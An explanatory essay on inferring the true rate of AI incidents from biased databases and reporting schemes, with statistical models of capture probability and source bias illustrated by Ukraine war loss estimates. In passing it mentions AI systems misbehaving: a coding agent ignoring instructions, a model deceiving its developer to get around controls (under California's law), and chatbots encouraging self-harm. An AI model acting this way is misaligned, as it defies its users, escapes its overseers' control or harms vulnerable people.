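# Estimating the true rate of AI incidents from biased sources: what bias terms can and cannot recover

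## What is the true rate of AI incidents, and why do counts not show it?

An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm, or in near harm if the record-keeper counts it. Several organisations record these events. Editors at the AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020, review submissions drawn largely from journalism. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that gathers incidents from news in many languages. Car makers in the United States must report certain crashes to the road-safety regulator, and some AI companies publish how many accounts they ban. All of these records are incomplete. The true rate is the number of incidents per unit of use, including those nobody recorded.

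Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gives four possible explanations for a doubling in recorded AI incidents: systems fail more often, people report more, detection has improved, or deployment has doubled. He argues that without a figure for deployment, the data cannot show which is correct. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, found that entries about generative and frontier AI in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. For the database as a whole, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but these totals change as editors add incidents to past years.

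### Three factors behind every count

A *source* is anything that yields a series of incident counts, such as a database, a company's disclosures or a mandatory reporting scheme. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could occur: miles driven, say, or conversations held. The *capture probability* is the chance that an incident which occurred ends up in a given source. Better reporting and better detection, which Santoro lists separately, both raise it. For any one source,

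$$\text{expected count} = \text{exposure} \times \text{true rate} \times \text{capture probability}.$$

The first two factors multiply to the number of incidents one would expect to occur, and the third takes the share that reaches the source. "Expected" means the long-run average, around which the actual count scatters. (The formula assumes that a source lists each incident once and lists nothing else, which real sources only approximate.)

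Here is the doubling from 100 to 200 again, with invented numbers for a chatbot.

| | Exposure (million conversations) | True rate (per million) | Incidents that occurred | Capture probability | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, more use | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, more danger | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
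| Second year, more reporting | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, a mixture | 400 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

The last column is the same in all four cases, so a reader who sees only that column can't tell them apart. In the mixture, the count doubled even though the risk per conversation fell by three quarters.

Knowing the exposure helps only partly, because dividing the count by exposure gives the true rate multiplied by the capture probability. Trout and colleagues compared the doubling of public incidents with business spending on access to frontier models, which grew 25-fold over the same two years. Incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level. If the true rate stayed flat, the capture probability must have fallen by a factor of more than eleven. A drop that large is conceivable for a source that depends on news coverage, since failures become less newsworthy as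 AI becomes routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that this growing underreporting far outweighs the extra attention AI now gets. Business spending is also an awkward measure of exposure for incidents that mostly affect consumers. They present the exercise as a comparison of growth speeds and say it does not estimate an absolute rate.

In a second case, all three factors change. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts mix up these factors. They estimated that US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. So harm rose by a factor of 1.7, exposure tripled, and the rate per conversation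 fell from 60% to about 33%. The matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve. By the formula, the capture probability must have risen 3.6-fold. Six of the twelve entries were safety tests or composite stories; without them, the count tripled and the implied rise in capture is 1.8-fold. Either way, someone reading only the database would have seen a fast-growing problem, although the estimated risk per conversation nearly halved.

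The estimate is rough, partly because it applies percentages that OpenAI published about its own models to every chatbot on the market. After simulating their uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put only 58.6% of the weight on the interpretation that use rose while harm per use did not. The estimate also depends on exposure figures that hardly exist for other kinds of harm, so researchers usually rely on proxies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for instance, describes a model that uses proxies for exposure and Google search trends to measure public attention, in the hope of separating a real change in risk from a burst of publicity.

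Capture also differs between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of incidents with corporate filings, acknowledges that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Mandatory reporting does not remove the problem. Under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires manufacturers to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. NHTSA cautions on the order's data page that a maker whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than others simply because it learns of more. The order also does not require companies to submit the miles their vehicles drove, so neither exposure nor capture can be determined from these counts.

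### Why anyone wants the rate

A regulator who ranks car makers by those crash counts could punish the one with the best sensors, or the one with the most cars on the road. Santoro points out that with mileage data, regulators can compare crashes per million miles across companies and over time. In a comment letter, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, urged the regulator to require standardised mileage reports. Mileage would correct for how much each company's cars are driven, but not for differences in their sensors.

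Insurers use the incident rate to set prices. Trout and colleagues describe the core of a premium as severity times probability times exposure, where the probability is per unit of exposure. If an insurer took that probability from a source that captures a tenth of incidents, it would, other things equal, charge a tenth of the right price.

Judging whether a safeguard worked also requires a rate, because use usually changes while the safeguard takes effect. MITRE (2025), a US non-profit research organisation, pooled mileage data from several manufacturers to test driver-assistance systems and got results in line with earlier studies. Chatbot safeguards are harder to judge because many work by detecting misuse, and better detection raises the count. According to Trout and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew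 5.8-fold. The ratio of these figures does not show whether each message became safer or OpenAI looked harder for misuse.

Someone planning crisis services needs to know the total number of people harmed more than the rate. That total can grow while the rate falls, as happened in the self-harm estimate. But the total is exposure times the true rate, so not knowing the capture probability makes it hard to estimate too.

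### Chance, belief and levels

Statistical models of incident counts start with the variation expected from chance. A shop that averages four customers an hour will sometimes get two and sometimes seven. If customers arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the *Poisson distribution* gives the probability of exactly $k$ arrivals as $e^{-m}m^k/k!$, where $m$ is the average. The shop has a 20% chance of getting exactly four customers in an hour and about a 5% chance of getting eight or more. The typical scatter is the square root of the average, so a source with an expected count of 100 will usually land within 10 or 20 of it, and chance would not explain a jump to 200. A source with an expected count of two a year will list nothing in roughly one year out of seven, which is a reason to be careful with the two self-harm entries of 2024. Real incidents also tend to cluster, since one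 widely read story prompts others, and this makes counts vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts.

If the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution, and each incident has the same independent chance of reaching the source, the recorded count also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to the product of the three factors in the formula. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) builds on this result to correct tuberculosis counts in Brazil, with population as the exposure.

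*Bayesian* models combine data with what one believed beforehand. For example, before looking outside, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that it rained. This is her *prior*. She then sees that the street is wet. The *likelihood* is how probable this evidence is under each explanation. The street is certain to be wet after rain, and has a 10% chance of being wet without it because a cleaning truck sometimes passes. Multiplying prior by likelihood for each explanation gives 0.20 for rain and 0.08 for no rain. Rain's share of the total is 0.20/0.28, or 71%, and this updated belief is the *posterior*. If the truck came every night, the street would be wet either way, so the evidence would favour neither explanation and the posterior would stay at 20%.

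A *hierarchical* model estimates many similar quantities together with the distribution they come from. For example, it might estimate the quality of each café in a city from online reviews. A café with two five-star reviews is probably good, but probably not the best in the city, so the model pulls its estimate towards the city average. The estimate for a café with two thousand reviews hardly moves. This *partial pooling* is useful when there are many units with little data each. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) applies it to 1,973 US colleges, where 42% of the yearly records show no reported assault, which does not prove that none occurred. Partial pooling cannot detect a bias that all units share, such as every reviewer in the city rating cafés one star too high.

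### What it means for a quantity to be identified

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind would narrow it to one value. When a city relies on residents to report fallen trees, the reports alone don't identify how many trees fell. Ten reports from a neighbourhood could mean that 20 trees fell and half were reported, or that 100 fell and one in ten was reported. Another decade of counts would give a more precise average number of reports, but wouldn't make either explanation more plausible relative to the other. The counts identify only the product of the number of fallen trees and the fraction reported.

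However, the answer depends on the kind of data. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, kept the duplicate reports that are left out of a simple count. The first report establishes that a tree is down, so the pace of further reports about the same tree shows how readily people there report. They found that some neighbourhoods report three times as quickly as others.

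Without extra data of that sort, a Bayesian model will still return an answer, but readers can misread it, because the answer depends on the priors when the data fit more than one explanation. Bradshaw and Blei studied college assault reports, which rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018 while student numbers stayed near 10.6 million. Either more assaults took place or students reported a larger share of them, and the counts fit both explanations. Bradshaw and Blei therefore used priors based on national crime statistics as a "tiebreaker" and concluded that reporting had risen. That may well be right, but their priors also let a college's reporting vary from year to year much more freely than its incidence, which makes increased reporting the likelier explanation for a rise before any data are considered.

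One possible way to estimate the true rate of AI incidents is to compare sources that cover the same events but disagree. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* (Radford, Dai and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to the war in Ukraine, where in one week of September 2022 the Russian defence minister put Russia's military dead at 5,937 and the Ukrainian ministry put them at 55,510. Radford and colleagues pooled 4,609 reports of losses and gave each source its own *bias term*. For incident counts, this term is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a source's expected count to the true count. A source that captures every incident once has a bias term of zero, and one that captures a tenth of them has a bias term of about −2.3. A model of AI incidents would use every database and disclosure series, estimate how far each one falls short, and correct for the shortfall. Can such a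 model recover the true rate?

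## How do the sources of AI incident data differ in what they catch?

What a source catches depends partly on how incidents get into it. In September 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed the case of an Australian patient who had let AI software transcribe her appointment with a urologist. The software falsely noted in her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. Other patients have presumably had similar errors in their notes, but few of those errors will reach an incident database.

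### Six filters between an incident and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident has to pass before it appears in a public database. The first is *detection*, which requires someone to notice the harm. The Australian patient found out about the false claim, but a patient who never reads her notes would not. Companies miss incidents too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The second filter is *attribution*, which requires someone to recognise the harm as an AI failure. This was easy for the patient because the clinic had asked for her consent to AI transcription, but a person whose bank refuses her a loan may never learn that software made the decision. The third is *recording*, which requires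 a record of the harm to be made and to survive. A medical note survives, but a phone call from a cloned voice usually leaves no record.

The record then has to reach someone who reports it (*disclosure*). The patient's story reached the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, but most complaints about a doctor's notes probably go no further than the clinic. Finally, the database has to pick up the report (*capture*), and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident (*scope*). The capture probability is the chance of passing all six filters, not just the one called capture.

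The capture probability is the product of the six pass rates, where each pass rate is the share of incidents reaching a filter that get through it. Six filters that each let 60% through would together let through less than 5%. Here are invented rates for three kinds of incident.

| Filter | Fatal robotaxi crash | AI error in a medical record | Biased credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 40% | 5% |
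| Attribution | 95% | 50% | 20% |
| Recording | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 95% | 5% | 10% |
| Capture | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Scope | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| **Capture probability** | **81%** | **0.4%** | **0.005%** |

Suppose that 100 such crashes, 10,000 errors in medical records and a million biased credit scores occurred in one year. On average, the database would gain 81 entries about crashes, 40 about medical records and 50 about credit scores. Crashes would make up nearly half of the entries but only about one in 10,000 of the incidents. A single capture probability for the whole database would average over these very different kinds of incident, so it would change whenever the mix changed, even if every rate in the table stayed the same.

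Capture probabilities as low as the one in the last column seem to occur. If Mengesha and colleagues' estimates of self-harm conversations are roughly right, the AI Incident Database had one entry for every 1.2 million harmful conversations in 2024 and one for every 330,000 in 2025.

Incidents are most likely to be recorded when they are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously about AI, and when the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. Bias cases that end in court and incidents found through academic surveys have a moderate chance of being recorded. Slow, diffuse harm is rarely recorded, especially when it affects people in poor or remote places. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking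 country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern.

### Three collections built on news

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in articles. In mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents. By then, according to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors sent 4,932. Most contributors submit an article when they happen to read one, though some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages. Human editors then decide what counts as an incident. (Entry numbers had reached 1,697 by September, but these need not equal the number of entries.)

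Seven submitters accounted for over 70% of the 657 incidents that the database held in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). One of the seven was the catch-all "anonymous". Daniel Atherton alone accounted for 23%. The most common source of articles was the *Guardian*, followed by *The Verge* and the *New York Times*.

The counts therefore depend partly on what these few people look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, says that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led the editors to search the local press and then look for older cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and do not measure how often harm occurred.

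The OECD's monitor uses software in place of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. Language models sort these into incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. They then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. By the OECD's figures, between 10 and 30 events a day remain. The OECD introduced this procedure in November 2024 and has been relabelling its older entries to match.

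The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026. By mid-September, its public listing showed about 17,048 incidents and hazards combined. This total is a poor measure of harm because recent hazards include a bank chief's warning about job cuts and a debate over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin.

The monitor also lists many incidents more than once. Its software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to end up as separate entries. Lawsuits and investigations often follow months or years after the harm, so one death can produce several entries. For their self-harm estimate, Mengesha and colleagues also searched the monitor and found 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025. Only four individual cases remained once they had removed duplicates and stories about general patterns. The much smaller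 AI Incident Database had eight individual cases for the same two years. (They searched only the part of the monitor that its own labels marked as relevant, so it may contain a few more.)

The software also sometimes merges unrelated incidents into one entry, which lowers the count. One entry from September 2026 combines a hack by OpenAI's agents during security tests with a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Duplicates and pattern stories seem to be the larger problem, though.

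AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", is a manually edited repository that accepts submissions from anyone. It held 905 entries in May 2024, and Agarwal and Nene found that 47% of them concerned the United States alone. It covers controversies as well as harms. One entry is about Adobe training its image generator on competitors' pictures, and another is about scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene point out that the journal case does not meet the OECD's definition of an incident. AIAAIC's own definition requires that an event "becomes public", so events that stay private are excluded by definition.

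*Whose Risks Count?* merged these three collections as they stood in early September 2026. It dropped the monitor's entries without actual harm and combined records of the same event, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 were in the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, and 6,129 were only in the OECD's monitor. Some duplicates probably remain, because records were kept separate when it was doubtful that they described the same event. Still, two thirds of the merged incidents would be missing without the monitor, so double counting doesn't fully explain its size.

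Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, reports that between February 2020 and July 2026 African countries accounted for about 4.2% of incidents in the AI Incident Database and 1.3% of those in the OECD's monitor. The continent has over 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. Lower use of AI could explain part of that gap, but not why Africa's share is three times higher in the AI Incident Database than in the OECD's monitor. A more likely reason for that difference is that the AI Incident Database's editors scan African news outlets and fact-checking services, while the OECD relies on what it calls reputable international outlets. The OECD's monitor may still hold more African incidents in total, because it is much larger. Most of the African entries are about deepfakes, scams and fraud, which Iradukunda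 suspects is because such harms are easier to discover than those inside institutions.

### Social media and legal duties

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searches social media for cases of AI systems acting against their users' wishes. It can catch failures too small for the news, such as a coding agent ignoring an instruction. But the user has to notice the behaviour and choose to post about it, and people who post about their coding agents are not typical of everyone who uses AI.

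A legal duty to report changes which incidents get disclosed, because a company must tell an authority even when the press isn't interested. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" from companies that provide or deploy high-risk systems, and from providers of general-purpose models that it classes as a systemic risk. A serious incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes near misses. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines for high-risk systems as two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest.

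California's law covers only a handful of frontier developers, and its threshold is much higher. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm results, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition.

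Outsiders can't see most of these reports. The EU reports go to national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and Mengesha and colleagues note that no rule requires anyone to combine or publish them. The laws in California and New York don't require the individual reports to be published either. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents as such. The US crash reports on automated driving are public, however. The AI Incident Database had hoped that companies and governments would share their own records, but according to an essay on its site, this has not happened as intended after eight years.

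| Source | Where reports come from | What it counts | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted articles, which human editors review | Harm and near harm | Depends on what a few people read |
| OECD monitor | News articles, which software sorts | Harm, with hazards under a separate label | Duplicates and stories about general patterns |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions and news, which editors review | Incidents and controversies | Includes disputes without clear harm |
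| Loss of Control Observatory | Social media posts | AI systems acting against their users' wishes | Depends on who posts |
| EU AI Act | Companies | Serious harm | No duty to publish |
| California, and New York from 2027 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm and some dangerous behaviour | Very few companies, no duty to publish individual reports |

### The sources count different events

Sources can classify the same event differently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights without hitting anyone. The AI Incident Database lists this as an incident because it counts near harm. Under the OECD's definition it would be a hazard, and it would not be a serious incident under the EU's law or a critical safety incident under California's. A model that deceives its developer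 without hurting anyone could be reportable in California but never appear in a newspaper.

Sources that agree on what counts as harm may still count incidents differently. Atherton's list has separate entries for two Florida families whom scammers targeted with AI-generated images of their missing dogs, but a single entry for more than 8,000 Discord users who reportedly lost their accounts because an automated system misjudged harmless images. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could enter this as one incident or as one per family, and it isn't clear when it began or ended. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the twelve self-harm entries from 2025 in the AI Incident Database represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all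 of them from two entries that described general patterns.

The bias term reflects duplicates and hazards as well as missed incidents. If a source that captures a tenth of incidents lists each of them 1.5 times on average, its term rises from −2.3 to −1.9, even though it captures no more incidents. If it also counts hazards, the term rises further and could become positive. A constant correction would still work if duplicates and hazards always made up the same share of entries. But that share can change, because a month of speeches about AI risk can add many hazards without any change in harm.

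The correction also depends on the topic. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The monitor supplied 24 times as many as the AI Incident Database, but across all topics it is about six times as large, or ten times including hazards. Part of the difference may come from how Jiao and colleagues credited incidents that appeared in several sources. If the rest is real, a model needs separate bias terms for different kinds of harm within each source.

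### News-based sources make many of the same errors

MIT's AI Incident Tracker and Our World in Data's chart of AI incidents both draw on the AI Incident Database and add no incidents to it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the tracker uses a language model to classify the database's reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a proposal for a database of failures by AI agents, also describes the tracker's records as re-annotated entries. The Our World in Data chart, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* by Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), takes the AI Incident Database's figures from Stanford's AI Index. A model that treated these as separate sources would count the same evidence several times and produce overconfident estimates.

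The three main collections are less closely related, but still not independent. AIAAIC was one of the seven largest submitters to the AI Incident Database in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same articles. An incident that no journalist covers will usually be missing from all three, which is also a problem for methods that estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between lists.

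In the invented medical-record example, the first four filters let through 0.8% of the 10,000 errors, so 80 reach the press. If one database picks up half of these reports and another picks up a quarter, they end up with 40 and 20 entries. Comparing the two counts shows that the first database catches twice as much as the second, but not that 9,920 errors never reached the press. The databases' bias terms are −5.5 and −6.2, and both include a *common bias* of −4.8, which comes from the filters they share.

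The bias that the databases share can also change over time. If newspapers lost interest in medical-record errors and reported half as many, the counts in both databases would fall by half, even if the errors were as common as before. The OECD's own analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), therefore treats the monitor's entries as a record of media coverage and tracks how attention shifts between 14 themes.

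Sources that do not depend on journalists would help, because their errors would differ more from those in news coverage. Social media posts are one possibility, though viral posts often become news stories. Mandatory company reports would be better, but few are public. They would also miss some of the same incidents that the news misses, since a company can only report harm that someone has noticed and traced to its system.

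## How does a model with a bias term for each source work?

The model starts from the formula for the expected count of a single source. Taking logarithms turns its product into a sum. For source $s$ in month $t$,

$$\log \mu_{s,t} = \log E_t + \log \lambda_t + b_s,$$

where $\mu_{s,t}$ is the expected count, $E_t$ the exposure, $\lambda_t$ the true rate and $b_s$ the source's bias term, which takes the place of the capture probability.

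Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot in one month, and 10 incidents occur per million conversations. For a source with a bias term of −2.3, the logarithm of the expected count is 4.6 + 2.3 − 2.3 = 4.6, so the expected count is 100. For a source with a bias term of −3.0, it is about 50. If the true rate doubles the next month, both expected counts double. The rate varies over time but is the same for every source, and each source has its own bias term, which stays constant.

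The bias terms let the model combine sources that cover different periods. If the smaller source had opened only in 2025, the total number of entries would have risen by half that year without any change in harm. The model would attribute the extra entries to the new source and leave its estimate of the true rate unchanged. However, the model assumes that each source's bias is constant. If coverage drifts, the model will tend to attribute the drift to a change in the true rate.

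### Pooling, smoothing and extra scatter

Partial pooling steadies the bias estimates of sources with few entries. It treats the bias terms as draws from one normal distribution with average $m$ and spread $\tau$. Suppose for the moment that the true count is known. The pooled estimate for a source is then roughly a weighted average of the source's own figure $\hat b_s$ and the group average:

$$b_s \approx w\,\hat b_s + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_s^2},$$

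where $\sigma_s$ is the chance error in the source's own figure. For the logarithm of a count, this error is about one divided by the square root of the count.

Suppose the sources in a group typically capture 10% of incidents, with a spread of 0.5, so about two thirds of them capture between 6% and 16%. One source lists 4 out of 100 incidents. Its chance error is also 0.5, so the weight is one half and its estimated capture moves from 4% to 6.3%. Another source lists 400 out of 10,000. Its chance error is 0.05, so its estimate stays at about 4%.

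Pooling helps if the sources resemble each other. If one is a mandatory reporting scheme with four entries and the rest are news databases, pooling could make the scheme's estimate worse by moving it towards an average that mostly reflects the news databases.

If a source's bias also varies with the type of harm, a model can give each combination of source and harm type its own bias term and pull these terms towards the source's average. The bias estimate for a type of harm with only three entries would then depend mostly on the source's bias for other types of harm.

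The model also has to constrain the true rate, because separate estimates for each month would vary widely when entries are few. Modellers often use a *spline*, a curve that joins short cubic pieces at points called knots, and add a prior that keeps neighbouring pieces similar. Each month's estimate then draws on data from the months around it, and the curve can fill a gap in the data. However, a curve that is too stiff would spread a sudden rise, such as one after the release of a faulty model, over several months.

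Clustering makes incident counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. The *negative binomial* distribution accounts for this with an extra parameter $\alpha$, which raises the variance from $\mu$ to $\mu + \alpha\mu^2$. With an expected count of 100 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 33 instead of 10, so a burst of entries shifts the fitted curve less. The change also limits the influence of very large sources. Under the Poisson distribution, a monthly count of 10,000 would determine its expected value to within about 1%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the error is about 32% and stays near that level for larger counts.

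The model does not protect against errors that several sources make at once. It treats the scatter in each source as independent, so if three databases all pick up the same wave of news stories, it counts the wave as three pieces of evidence.

### A worked case: losses in Ukraine

Radford and colleagues applied such a model to the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. They grouped their 4,609 claims by who made them, not by which outlet repeated them. Ukrainian sources made 3,858 of the claims, or 84%. The other six groups were Russian sources (247), open-source investigators (169), the United Nations (78), US sources (71), British sources (32) and everyone else (154).

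The claims cover 21 categories of loss, from tanks to civilian deaths. Of these claims, 96.5% are running totals since the invasion, and the rest are losses for a single day. Some running totals fall over time, which a true total cannot do, and some days have several contradictory figures.

For each category and country, the model fits a curve of daily losses made up of a constant, a straight-line trend and a spline with 150 knots. The curves for different categories can move together, so frequent reports about one kind of loss help fill gaps in the reports about another. For example, there were 501 reports about Russian tanks but only 44 about Russian military injuries. The model has no exposure term because it estimates the number of losses, not a rate per soldier.

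A claim about the total up to day $d$ then follows

$$\log(\text{expected claim}) = \log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{d} L_k\Big) + b,$$

where $L_k$ is the expected true loss on day $k$ and $b$ is the bias term. Further terms adjust for claims such as "at least 50" or the upper end of a range. Running totals get the negative binomial distribution and daily figures the Poisson.

The bias terms have two levels:

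$$b_{c,p} \sim \text{Normal}(m_p, \sigma_p), \qquad m_p \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma).$$

Here $c$ is a category of loss and $p$ is a pairing of source and country, such as Russian claims about Ukrainian losses. Russian claims about Ukrainian tanks, helicopters and deaths each have their own bias term, and the model pulls these terms towards a common average for that pairing. This seems sensible, since a ministry that exaggerates the enemy's tank losses probably exaggerates other losses too. Radford and colleagues chose this structure because some groups and categories have far more reports than others.

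The averages have a prior centred on zero, which means no bias. Radford and colleagues call this the conservative choice, because it treats a source as unbiased until there is evidence otherwise. They add that an average other than zero would express a belief in some systematic bias. *Estimating troop losses on both sides in the Russia-Ukraine war*, a plain-language article by Radford, Dai and colleagues, explains that the data then show which sources consistently report more or less than others. To estimate the losses, Radford and colleagues set the bias terms to zero, which gives the figure that an unbiased source would be expected to report. The choice of zero therefore also sets the level of the estimates, because the claims alone fit many combinations of losses and biases.

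The model estimated that 76,687 Russian soldiers had died by 23 February 2023. The 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, was 38,670 to 139,772. For Ukraine, the estimate was 17,223 (6,219 to 39,105). The model also estimated how many deaths each side reported for every death that occurred.

| | Russian sources | Ukrainian sources |
|---|---|---|
| Russian military deaths | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) | Nearly 2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
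| Ukrainian military deaths | 4.3 | No evidence of bias |

The bias terms for the Russian sources are therefore about −1.2 for Russian deaths and +1.5 for Ukrainian deaths. The bottom right entry is only weak evidence that Ukraine reported its own dead accurately, because the model had just 67 reports about Ukrainian military deaths. With so few reports, a prior centred on zero will often produce an estimate of no bias.

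### How the Russian figure compares with later evidence

Two independent Russian news outlets, Mediazona and Meduza, used inheritance records to estimate Russian deaths without relying on either army's claims. First they calculated how many more inheritance cases notaries had opened for men under 50 than one would expect from the number for women of the same age. Then they checked what share of soldiers known to have died had an inheritance case. If half did, 300 extra cases would mean 600 deaths.

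Mediazona's *At least 47,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine* (2023) gives about 25,000 deaths by the end of 2022 and 47,000 (95% interval 40,000 to 55,000) by 27 May 2023. Dmitry Kobak, a data scientist at the University of Tübingen, separately calculated 24,000 excess deaths for 2022 from official mortality statistics.

Chance alone seems very unlikely to explain the difference between male and female deaths here, although Sergei Scherbov, a demographer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How many Russians have died in Ukraine?*, warned that it could produce such differences. Among people aged 20 to 24, 7,591 men and 1,589 women died in 2022. At the peacetime ratio of 2.8 men per woman, about 4,450 men would have died, so the excess was more than 3,100. Poisson variation in both counts would typically change that excess by about 140.

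The model's estimate is for 23 February 2023, which falls between the outlets' two dates. If deaths had occurred at a constant rate between those dates, the toll by then would have been about 33,000. The real rate was probably higher at first, since Mediazona's *Russia suffers 75,000 military deaths in Ukraine war by end of 2023* (2024) reports up to 2,000 deaths a week between January and March. At 2,000 a week, the toll would have reached about 40,000. The model's central estimate is roughly twice as high, and its interval only just includes 40,000.

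The model's estimate for an earlier date was also higher than the inheritance records, with 31,532 Russian deaths by 21 September 2022, more than the records show for the whole of that year. In *War fatalities in Russia in 2022–2023 estimated via excess male mortality* (2024), Kobak, Bessudnov and colleagues later put the 2022 total even lower, at 20,600, after excluding deaths from HIV.

Part of the gap comes from scope, because the outlets' figures leave out men over 50 and fighters from the Russian-controlled forces of Donetsk and Luhansk, while some of the claims in the model may include them. Leaving out older men probably matters little, since official statistics showed no unusual excess of deaths among them in 2022. Missing soldiers are a bigger concern, because they enter the records only when someone registers their deaths.

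A captured Russian list from the first weeks of the war gives some idea of the possible size. It listed 61 dead and 44 missing soldiers of one tank army. Mediazona inferred from the share who later appeared in the inheritance registry that Russia had not recovered about half of the missing men's bodies. That would add roughly a quarter to the registered deaths. Mediazona warns against applying this to other units, since the tank army was nearly surrounded and had to retreat. Even if the same increase applied everywhere, the toll would be 41,000 to 50,000, well below 76,687.

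The outlets' totals have risen steeply since then. Mediazona's *352,000 deaths in four years* (2026) covers the period to the end of 2025, and Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) gives about 700,000 deaths by September 2026. We can learn little about the first year from these revisions, because much of the increase reflects later fighting. The May 2026 estimate also raised the age limit to 59 and added about 90,000 deaths that courts had declared or that officials had registered late.

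Mediazona found that the leaked records from Russia's statistics agency largely confirmed its earlier estimates, though these had been too low for missing soldiers. According to Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026), officials still register deaths from 2022 and 2023, but only rarely. The model's central estimate would be right only if about as many deaths were still unregistered as have already been counted.

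The model therefore probably overestimated Russian deaths by a wide margin. One likely reason is that Ukrainian sources supplied most of the claims, while the prior favoured small biases. If the inheritance records are right, Ukrainian sources overstated Russian deaths about fourfold, not twofold. The model did much better on the direction of the biases, correctly finding that Russia understated its own deaths and that Ukraine exaggerated them.

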